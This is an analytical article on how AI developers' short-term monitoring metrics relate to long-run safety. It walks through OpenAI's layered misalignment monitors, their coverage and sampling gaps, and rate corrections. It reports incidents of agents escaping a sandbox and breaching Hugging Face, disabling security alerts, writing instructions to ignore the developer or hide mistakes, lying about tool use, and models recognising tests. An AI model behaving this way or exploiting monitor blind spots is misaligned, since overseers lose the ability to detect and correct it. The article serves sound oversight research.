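# Inferring long-run AI safety from short-term monitoring metrics

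## Short-term monitoring metrics and the long-run outcomes they stand for

AI developers monitor their systems during training, testing and use, and compute metrics such as how many sessions looked suspicious, how often an agent exceeded its permissions, and how many alerts went to a human reviewer. These metrics change within hours or weeks. Boards and regulators mostly want to know whether serious failures are becoming rarer and whether the developer will still be careful in five years. Inferring these long-run outcomes from short-term metrics takes several steps, and each can fail on its own.

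Suppose a company rents out AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Its monitor flagged 8 of every 1,000 sessions as suspicious in March and 4 of every 1,000 in April, and the board asks whether the company has become safer. The rate could have fallen because the agents misbehave less, because an update made the monitor worse at detecting misbehavior, because a large new customer added thousands of easy sessions with little to flag, or because the agents behave as they did in March but leave fewer traces. Only the first explanation would be good news, and even that would not establish how the agents will behave after April.

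### The terms

The number on the board's chart is a flag rate, the share of monitored sessions that a monitor marks as suspicious. A flag rate is a type of monitoring metric, a number that a developer computes regularly from an AI system's behaviour in training, testing or use. Many of these metrics track misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer or the user intended. A long-run outcome is what the overseer ultimately cares about but can observe only after months or years. For this company, it might be how many times its agents do serious damage in the next five years, for example by breaking into another firm's network.

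People who work on industrial safety distinguish lagging indicators, which measure harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which change before the outcome and are used to anticipate it. For decades industry relied mainly on lagging indicators such as injury rates, according to *Challenge of Safety Metrics* (2025), from the US National Safety Council's Campbell Institute. The National Academies' *Tracking Safety Leading Indicators to Improve DOT Employee Safety Performance* (2025) describes lagging indicators as prevalent but insufficient. Leveson writes in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* that leading indicators are meant to identify the potential for an accident before it occurs.

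For an AI developer, last year's count of confirmed break-ins by its agents is a lagging indicator. The share of sessions in which a safeguard stopped an agent's attempt to get round an access restriction may be a leading indicator, but the developer can only check this against later outcomes. A single flagged session can serve as both kinds of indicator, since it records misbehaviour that has already happened and may also warn of something worse.

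A surrogate is a short-term measure that people use in place of the long-run outcome to judge an intervention. For example, the company uses the flag rate as a surrogate if it keeps a new training method because the flag rate fell, without waiting to count serious failures. Statisticians have worked out formal conditions under which this substitution is sound, and a correlation between the two measures is not enough to meet them.

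Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation handles risk when no rule or inspector forces it to act. At an AI developer, for example, it affects whether an engineer who notices odd agent logs the evening before a launch reports them, and whether her manager then delays the launch. Monitors of AI behaviour don't measure safety culture directly.

### From behaviour to outcome

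Five links connect an agent's behaviour today to a company's record in five years: from the behaviour to a monitor that examines it, then to a rate that the monitoring team reports, to a decision that managers take, to a change in how the organisation works, and finally to the record. The times in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates. Those in the first two rows are based partly on timings that OpenAI has published, and the others largely on judgement.

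| Link | Rough time | What can break |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour to monitor | Minutes to hours | The monitor misses the case or never examines the session |
| Monitor to reported rate | Days to months | The mix of users and tasks shifts, so two rates are no longer comparable |
| Reported rate to decision | Hours to weeks | Managers take a quieter monitor for a safer model, or see the warning and go ahead |
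| Decision to change in the organisation | Months to years | The company repairs one fault and keeps the habits that produced it |
| Change in the organisation to long-run outcome | Years | A more capable model arrives, and the old precautions do not hold it |

Monitoring can produce results within minutes. In September 2026, a model in a live training run at OpenAI found a way onto the internet from an environment that should have had no access to it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, drawing on the company's own account, reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened containment. The company also replayed the recorded behaviour from a July incident in which its agents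 escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and then breached the software platform Hugging Face. In the replay, the strengthened system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach. This result is encouraging, but the company already knew about the incident, so the test does not show how the system would perform on an unfamiliar one.

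These figures measure the time to an alarm, which a single bad session can trigger. Estimating a rate takes thousands of comparable sessions. OpenAI acknowledges that changing users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models, that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that safeguards which block an action also hide what the model would have done without them. Sometimes the misbehaviour damages the monitoring itself. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A lapse like that could reduce the weekly number of alerts and so look like an improvement.

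People outside the company wait longer than its staff to learn how a model has behaved. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports on behaviour it had observed over the previous six months. A regulator who depends on such reports may therefore learn about a model's behaviour as much as six months after the company observed it.

Decisions can follow quickly when somebody has the authority to stop a run. OpenAI tracks misalignment flags across the steps of reinforcement learning and uses them when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause. Release decisions involve more evidence and more people. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each stage of development, with possible review by an internal advisory group and oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The company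 has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. It says it held back one model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its standards.

It is harder to estimate how long decisions take to change an organisation. Between the Hugging Face incident in July and that post in November, OpenAI restructured its research systems and cut frontier training off from the live internet, so four months are enough to introduce new technical barriers and procedures. But four months are too short to show whether engineers and managers have also come to weigh risk differently, and whether they will keep doing so when a competitor is ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, notes that several leading developers have voluntarily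 adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on their long-term effectiveness is limited. It also cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

The whole chain is less likely to hold than any one of its five links. If each link held with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chain would hold about one time in three.

### Why overseers use fast measures anyway

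In a December 2026 statement on how it measures alignment, OpenAI said that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, "so we rely on proxies", meaning evaluations and observations in more constrained settings. The company uses fixed sets of test tasks, observation of models in training and real work, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. It says a central research question is how well these measurements generalise to unfamiliar situations.

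One reason to rely on proxies is that serious failures are rare. Suppose a developer's systems cause one serious failure every two years on average, and a reform halves that rate to one every four years. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of a year with none is about 61% without the reform (e^−0.5) and about 78% with it (e^−0.25). Because a year without a failure is likely either way, it is weak evidence about whether the reform worked. The board would need many years of observation to distinguish the two cases.

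AI safety monitoring does not have many years of data on the same product, and by the time a long-run record exists, few people still use the systems it covers. In November 2026 OpenAI cited GPT‑6.1 Astra as a model it had held back, and by December it had published documentation for GPT‑6.2. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

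Waiting for data on the worst outcomes means waiting for the harm to happen. Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. A fast metric can help them act before the harm occurs, provided the metric is related to that harm.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues judge monitoring mechanisms versatile and often effective, and able to prevent many kinds of unintentional harm. A company that deploys an AI system can inspect its inputs, filter its outputs or read its written reasoning, and step in when something looks wrong. They are less confident about deliberate attacks on the safeguards, and about cases where a developer trains a system on its monitor's scores, which can make the monitor unreliable. Their praise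 is mostly for catching and stopping individual bad actions. Evidence that monitoring can do this doesn't show that a monitoring metric can forecast outcomes over the next five years.

Measures of long-run outcomes are also inadequate. Bengio and colleagues find that too few incidents are reported and tracked to judge confidently whether today's safety practices work. Mature safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a quantified reliability threshold, but computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Research has not concentrated on this gap either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys unsolved problems from the planning of risk management through to mitigation, but leaves out monitoring and review to keep the scope manageable. Overseers must often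 either use a short-term metric whose meaning is uncertain or go without a metric.

### Describing, predicting and steering

The board needs to know whether the metric describes the present correctly, whether it predicts the future, and whether acting on it improves the future.

Description, prediction and steering each need different evidence. To check the description, the company can have people read a random sample of April's sessions, both flagged and unflagged, and count the misbehaviour. At a rate of a few cases per thousand sessions, some weeks of reading might give a usable answer. Checking prediction requires a history of earlier months or earlier models that shows whether low flag rates came before periods with few failures. A company that has never had a serious failure has no such history of its own. Checking steering requires comparing what happened when somebody acted on the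 metric with what would have happened otherwise, and this evidence is the hardest of the three to get.

A metric can meet one of these criteria and fail another. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", roughly reasoning about what a test is meant to measure, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. The tests therefore underestimated how well those models behaved in use. Yet models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. Conversely, April's flag rate may be exactly right for April but useless as a forecast because the company replaces the model in June.

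A metric that predicts long-run safety may not improve safety when it becomes a target. Suppose that developers whose staff open alerts within an hour have fewer serious failures, because careful people both respond quickly and prevent failures. Response speed would then predict failures fairly well. But a bonus for opening alerts quickly would make staff open them sooner without making them more careful, so serious failures might not decrease.

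Safety professionals have conflated these uses for years. *Leading indicators of system safety*, by Reiman and Pietikäinen, distinguishes monitoring a system's safety from driving it, and observes that organisations use the same leading indicators for both, explicitly or implicitly. According to Safety+Health's *Experts define leading indicators, characteristics*, a Campbell Institute panel agreed to define leading indicators as "proactive, preventative, and predictive measures" that monitor current performance and can drive the removal or control of risks. This definition combines description, prediction and steering, as if a measure that did one would also do the others. The institute's 2025 report is more sceptical about steering, stating that "metrics don't drive change; people do."

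OpenAI deliberately keeps some of these uses apart. Flags inform the decision to pause a run, but when a monitor flags a training sample, the company leaves the model's reward for that sample unchanged, NDTV Profit reports. It gives up this way of shaping the model's behavior to keep the metric accurate. A model that lost reward whenever its misconduct was detected might learn to hide the misconduct. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its relation to what it measured once it becomes a target.

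Some evidence that careful steering works comes from a developer. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and built adversarial evaluations from the failures it had seen. It found that improving on those evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. This is the right kind of claim because it concerns what happens when people act on a measure. But in the same overhaul, the company rebuilt its monitoring and worked on the model's tendency to act without permission, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the evaluations. Developers also rely on monitoring to tell whether behaviour in production is safer. Whether safer behaviour leads to fewer serious failures over the following years depends on the slow links, which nobody has yet had time to observe.

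## How monitoring turns AI behaviour into a reported rate

A large developer's agents run far more sessions than people could read, so OpenAI screens their activity in stages, with light automated checks on much of it and more intensive checks on whatever looks suspicious. OpenAI's post *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response.

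### Four automated layers and a human alert

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that detect worrying patterns in the numbers a neural network computes internally. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts extra false alarms. It is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), so it also passes a random 5% of the activity they did not flag to layer 1. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to layer 1.

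At layer 1, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, tool use and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. If it flags something, an investigating agent takes over at layer 2. This agent can read the full history of the case, run code in an isolated environment and check the purpose of an evaluation, because an apparent break-in may be what a cybersecurity test required. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security, where somebody may need to step in, and for alignment, where the behaviour may be worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

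Layer 3 applies to sensitive workloads. It compares the agent's transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs, before the security investigator decides whether to alert a person. NDTV Profit reports that high-priority alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes when paging is on, and that some critical alerts pause the workload automatically.

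OpenAI limits paging because there are too many false alarms. Diario TI reports that only frontier training can page staff at any hour. Other traffic pages them only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched paging off for internal Codex use. A monthly count of human alerts would therefore depend partly on staff schedules, and internal Codex use would add nothing to it, however the agents behaved.

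A system like this produces several flag rates for the same month. If the probes flag 3% of sessions, the reviewer upholds a tenth of those flags, and the investigator upholds half of what the reviewer sends on, the company could report 3%, 0.3% or 0.15%. A board that hears 0.3% in spring and 0.15% in summer needs to know whether both figures came from the same layer.

Misses add up across the layers too. If the probes catch 90% of real cases, the reviewer catches 80% of those that reach it, and the investigator catches 90% of those the reviewer passes on, the whole system catches about 65%. Sending the reviewer a random 5% of the sessions the probes clear hardly changes that total, but it lets the company estimate how many cases the probes miss. Suppose the probes clear 98,000 sessions, 4,900 of these go to the reviewer, and 3 turn out to be real cases. Scaling up by 20 gives about 60 missed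 cases among the 98,000. Because this estimate is based on only three cases, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 12 to 175. It also leaves out any cases the reviewer fails to recognise.

### The Hugging Face replay

When OpenAI replayed the July 2026 incident, this expanded system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models were undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations at the time and also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

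OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running during the original evaluations. The replay is the company's own reconstruction, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of it.

The replay is a single trial of the monitor's recall. A system that caught 5% of such incidents would still pass a test like this one time in twenty, so one success rules out very little. OpenAI also tests its monitors on other recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but the October post gives no numerical detection rates. Without them, an outsider who knew OpenAI's flag rate could not work out how often its models misbehave.

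### From the flag rate to the true rate

Flags come from two groups of sessions: real cases that the monitor catches, and harmless sessions that it flags by mistake. In symbols:

flag rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For example, if a hypothetical developer's monitor flags 0.30% of sessions, with a false-positive rate of 0.10% and a recall of 60%, the true rate is 0.0020 / 0.599, or about 0.33%. Recall could then drop to 40% while the agents behave as before.

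| Per 100,000 sessions (rounded) | Recall 60% | Recall 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 334 | 334 |
| Real cases flagged | 200 | 134 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Total flags | 300 | 234 |
| Flag rate | 0.30% | 0.23% |

The flag rate falls by more than a fifth. If the monitoring team doesn't know that recall has dropped and still uses 60% in the formula, it will report a true rate of 0.22%. The board would then see the reported rate fall by a third, although only the monitor's recall had changed.

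The false-positive rate matters just as much when real cases are this rare. If it were 0.20% instead of 0.10%, the same 300 flags would imply a true rate of only 0.17%. This error is fairly easy to check, because staff can read the 300 flagged sessions and count the harmless ones. Recall is harder to check, because the 134 missed cases sit among 99,700 unflagged sessions, about one in every 750. Finding 30 of them by random reading would take more than 22,000 sessions. Running staged misbehaviour through the monitor and counting the catches takes much less work, but a monitor may do better on staged cases than on real ones.

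Recall can shift for several reasons, including a change of the model inside the monitor. OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT‑5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two sibling models, Terra and Luna, although it attributes part of the advantage to having optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol.

Recall can also fall when the developer changes the model but not the monitor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, as stating that GPT‑6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT‑6 Astra in some tests. A lower flag rate for the newer model could therefore mean either that it misbehaves less or that the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour.

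The flag rate can depend even more on what the developer gives the monitor to examine. Diario TI (2026) cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, about an incident with Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's chain of thought and about 50% when it could not.

The formula also works only if people agree on what counts as a real case. Google DeepMind ran a prototype monitor on about a million coding-agent tasks and concluded that most flagged events reflected misunderstanding or excessive zeal rather than adversarial intent. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misread an instruction has still done something its user didn't intend, so it counts as misaligned in the broad sense. A team that counts only deliberate evasion would report a much lower rate from the same flags. Either definition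 is defensible if the team uses the same one in every report.

### Coverage and sampling

The correction applies only to activity that the monitor examined. OpenAI says it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs, evaluations, environments where the model can use tools, and internal Codex traffic for models at least as capable as GPT‑6 Astra. It covers most workloads for somewhat weaker models. Its monitoring of customers' use is narrower, and NDTV Profit reports that it does not routinely send flagged cases to the company's human reviewers, so false alarms there are harder to identify. Outside reviewers found gaps in the coverage of an earlier version of the internal system. They had not verified the company's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

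Gaps in monitoring matter most when the unmonitored activity differs from the rest. Suppose a monitor covers 90% of sessions and the true rate of misbehaviour among them is 0.33%. If the other 10% are similar, the overall rate is also 0.33%. If their rate is 3%, the overall rate is about 0.60%, nearly twice what the company reports. The July evaluations are a real example. They produced OpenAI's best-known failure of the year, but they could not have added any flags to its misalignment figures because the monitors were off.

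A developer may also review only a sample of the traffic it nominally monitors. Anthropic reviews transcripts of its internal use after the fact. ai.rud.is (2026), a blog post on Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), describes two monitors that do this at various sampling rates. Extended-thinking completions from common agent set-ups get full review. Diario TI gives a sampling rate of 0.2% for part of the remaining traffic, which it attributes to the same risk report. It adds that the incidents from Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations fell within this part.

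Suppose 100 transcripts contain misbehaviour and 0.2% of all transcripts are sampled. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the 100 is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. With a recall of 60%, the chance of flagging at least one drops to about 11%. There would have to be about 1,500 bad transcripts for a 95% chance of sampling at least one.

A 0.2% sample can be enough to measure a common fault. If 1% of ten million transcripts involved some minor fault, a random sample of 20,000 would contain about 200 examples, enough for a decent estimate of the rate. The same sample is nearly useless for finding a handful of serious cases. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a wider search, in which Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations where its models had reached the open internet. Investigators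 can search on that scale for one known pattern, but a routine monitor also has to detect problems that nobody has described yet.

Different sampling rates also make it easy to combine figures wrongly. For example, a developer might have two streams of a million transcripts each. It reviews all of the first and finds 1,000 flags, then reviews 2,000 transcripts (0.2%) from the second and finds 6. Dividing all 1,006 flags by all 1,002,000 reviewed transcripts gives 0.10%. But each transcript reviewed in the second stream represents 500, so the 6 flags represent about 3,000. The correct combined rate is therefore about 4,000 in two million, or 0.20%, and most of that estimate is extrapolated from the 6 flags in the second stream.

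Coverage also changes over time. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from the end of August 2026, that it has expanded its offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. This improves safety practice, but it will probably also raise the number of flags. A chart that doesn't mark the change would make Anthropic's agents appear to be getting worse. A developer can avoid this by running the old and new monitoring side by side for a month and using the overlap to join the two series.

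### Exposure

Even a complete count of real cases doesn't show whether a system has become safer, because the amount of use changes too. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that raw incident counts depend on at least three things: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often harm occurs per unit of use. They define exposure as the opportunity for harm, and estimate harm and exposure separately.

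Their example is US users who talk to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

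Total harm rose by about two thirds while harm per conversation fell by almost half. People planning crisis services need the total, while harm per conversation is more useful for judging whether newer models respond better. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", but warn that total harm can still be large and growing when the label applies.

The estimates are rough. Nobody has published a direct count of these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues began with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They multiplied that percentage by the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot, which grew from about 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then multiplied the result by the share of undesired responses suggested by OpenAI's own tests: about 60% until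 July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This method assumes that one company's data represent the whole industry and that responses to deliberately challenging conversations are typical of responses in general. When the team allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the "mitigating" label received a weight of only 58.6%. Another 31.6% went to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating", the label for cases where harm per use is rising too.

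Counting incidents from news reports would have been worse. In the public AI Incident Database, the team found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two composite stories in 2025 that each covered many cases. In a similar OECD database, after the team removed composites and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, with harm counts of one and four. Depending on the source, the increase was a factor of 1.7, 4 or more than 5,000.

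For AI agents, the choice of denominator can reverse the trend. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 one-hour sessions in March, with 300 cases of misbehaviour. By June customers are giving it longer jobs, and it completes 100,000 four-hour sessions with 600 cases. The misbehaviour rate has doubled from 3 to 6 per 1,000 sessions, but halved from 3 to 1.5 per 1,000 agent hours. Hours are probably the fairer measure of how the agent behaves, since a long session gives it more chances to go wrong. The number of times the agent ran into an access restriction might be a better denominator still, because each encounter is a chance to try to get round one. A developer would have to log these encounters whether or not misbehaviour followed.

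Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute levels because a stable bias cancels out when one period is compared with another. If a monitor always catches 60% of cases and the team removes the false positives, it understates every month's rate by the same proportion. But the comparison needs a fixed method of measurement, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their monitoring within months. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a partial remedy, in which different models continue the same fixed set of past conversations. Changes in customers' tasks then can't distort the comparison, but the rates still depend on whatever detects the failures.

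### Why published incident reports are not rates

People outside a company mostly learn about misbehaviour from individual cases. When OpenAI introduced its misalignment reporting framework in September 2026 with six reports, it warned that they "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

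The warning is necessary because of how OpenAI selects cases. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that the company prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These criteria are sensible for choosing cases that other developers can learn from, but they also mean that agents could exceed their permissions in a familiar way a thousand times a week without prompting a new report, while a single strange episode might prompt one. Any employee can propose a case and technical staff decide whether to disclose it, so a case that no employee raises goes unreported.

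The number of reports also depends on how easily OpenAI can publish them. Before the framework, it often waited to combine several instances in one report, or included them in a new model's system card. Under the framework, it can publish before it has fully explained or fixed the behaviour. If twenty reports appear in 2027, part of the increase may come from the new procedure.

Late discovery distorts incident counts for the most recent months. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives dates for two of OpenAI's six incidents. One occurred on 15 May and was discovered ten days later, and the other occurred on 18 July and was discovered on 9 August. At Anthropic, a model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company found out 72 days later, on 28 September. A chart of known incidents made at the end of August would have omitted that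 one. Even if behaviour is constant, the latest months on such a chart will usually look better than they do once it is updated a few months later.

In the July case, an unreleased model wrote stray instructions into the summaries it uses to continue long tasks, including one to disregard the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries and called the behaviour extremely rare, but a rate also requires the total number of summaries checked. For a related problem, in which models wrote instructions to conceal mistakes from the user, Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected it in 2.15% of monitored summaries during the training of GPT‑5.6 Sol and 0.27% during the training of GPT‑6 Astra.

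The drop from 2.15% for Sol to 0.27% for Astra is eightfold, which is probably too large for a weaker monitor alone to explain. If the models had behaved identically, the monitor's recall would have had to fall from, say, 80% to 10%. If both figures are raw flag rates and the monitor's false-positive rate stayed the same, that rate can't be much above 0.27%, or Astra's summaries would have produced more flags. At least about 1.9 of Sol's 2.15 percentage points must therefore be real cases. Astra's 0.27% could be mostly false alarms, but the monitor could also have missed real cases. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that the behaviour became less common between the two training runs, but much weaker evidence of how common it still is. Both figures also come from training, where the tasks may differ from those that customers set.

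## Whether a measured rate predicts the next model's behaviour in use

Before releasing a new model, a developer has test results for it but records of customer use only for the old one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed old ChatGPT conversations with new OpenAI models, used the results to forecast how often each model would misbehave after release, and compared the forecasts with real traffic.

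### Replaying old conversations

The team picks a random user message from recent traffic and deletes everything after it in the conversation. The new model then writes the next reply. Another language model, the grader, checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing the results of a web search or helping with a violent crime. The share of replies in which the grader finds a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast for that kind. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to the new model's real replies.

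Suppose a user asked GPT‑5.2 for sources on a medical question and then wrote "check that the second one is real". The team would give GPT‑5.4 the conversation up to and including that request. If GPT‑5.4 falsely claimed to have looked up the source, the grader would count the reply as lying about tools.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT‑5, GPT‑5.1, GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4. It left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The main results therefore describe ordinary consumer chat.

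Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2 retrospectively. For GPT‑5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the outcomes on 21 April. The revised forecasts therefore came after the release but before the team had seen the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts, and both corrections made its own method look worse.

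### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7. The paper's category figures for GPT‑5.4 alone give the same median error.

For GPT‑5.4, simply assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one also gives a median error of about 1.5. The data did not support the team's prediction that simulation would do better than this. Simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66).

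Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across all three forecast releases. A high correlation is easy to get because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others. For GPT‑5.4, the published category rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecast and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT‑5.2's rates.

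Simulation did better where behaviour changed more. It was closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This split somewhat favours the simulation, because a no-change forecast must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group, and nobody knows before release which categories will be in that group. But a developer mainly wants warning of changes, which a no-change forecast cannot give.

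The four categories below show how uneven the forecasts were.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT‑5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT‑5.4 | GPT‑5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools rose threefold, almost exactly as forecast. Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web, also tripled, but its forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and would have led a manager to think the problem was nearly solved.

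To find the cause of such errors, the team replayed GPT‑5.4's own conversations with GPT‑5.4. The model and the users were the same, so any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. The team says it has since fixed the software difference it suspects was mainly responsible, so forecasts for later models should show whether it was right.

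OpenAI's existing tests, called "Challenging Prompts", predicted changes less accurately than simulation. They use real user messages that had led earlier models to misbehave, and they cover only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. Among the 13 cases in which a category's rate changed by at least 1.5 between releases, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the tests in 7. Three of the tests' six misses concerned extremism, where neither the old nor the new model produced an unsafe reply in the test, so the results didn't indicate a direction. The tests were right in 7 of the other 10 cases.

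Simulation also estimated GPT‑5.4's rates better than the tests did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues caution against treating this as confirmation, because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they registered before release were better in 7 of 9 categories, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

The forecast and the outcome both come from the same grader, so they can match closely even if the grader is wrong. The flag rate still has to be corrected to get the true rate.

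### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4 in 2023 and 2024. The team replayed 100,000 of them with each of GPT‑5.1, GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better in a category, which is better than chance but not reliable enough for an auditor to depend on for a single comparison.

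The companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), added two more OpenAI models and found that the errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Old chats are not useful for predicting these failures because WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools, which contain few situations where the failures could arise.

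Sheahan and Carroll also compared models from several developers. They used GPT‑5.4 to judge replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, then compared the ranking with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial scenarios designed to bring out serious misconduct. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 out of 55 pairs of models. If Petri's scores reflect serious misconduct, this suggests that everyday faults could help to predict it. But everyday faults such as made-up facts may drive the scores instead, and then the agreement would not be evidence about serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is correct. The two measures also followed a similar trend over time, and any two measures that do so tend to rank old and new models alike.

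### Evaluation awareness

Replaying real conversations also makes models less likely to detect that they are being tested, as they often do in ordinary tests. This detection is called evaluation awareness. A model that detects a test may behave differently, in which case the result is weak evidence of how it behaves with customers.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT‑5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They searched the model's chain of thought for explicit statements that its alignment was being tested. They also searched it for metagaming, which here means any reasoning about how the model will be graded or overseen.

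| Share of transcripts | Real use | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy identifies a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The difference is very large. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" were enough to identify many tests as tests. The low figures for replayed conversations are good evidence that ordinary chats don't look like tests to GPT‑5.2. The last two rows could still understate awareness in all settings, because they include only awareness that the model writes in its reasoning.

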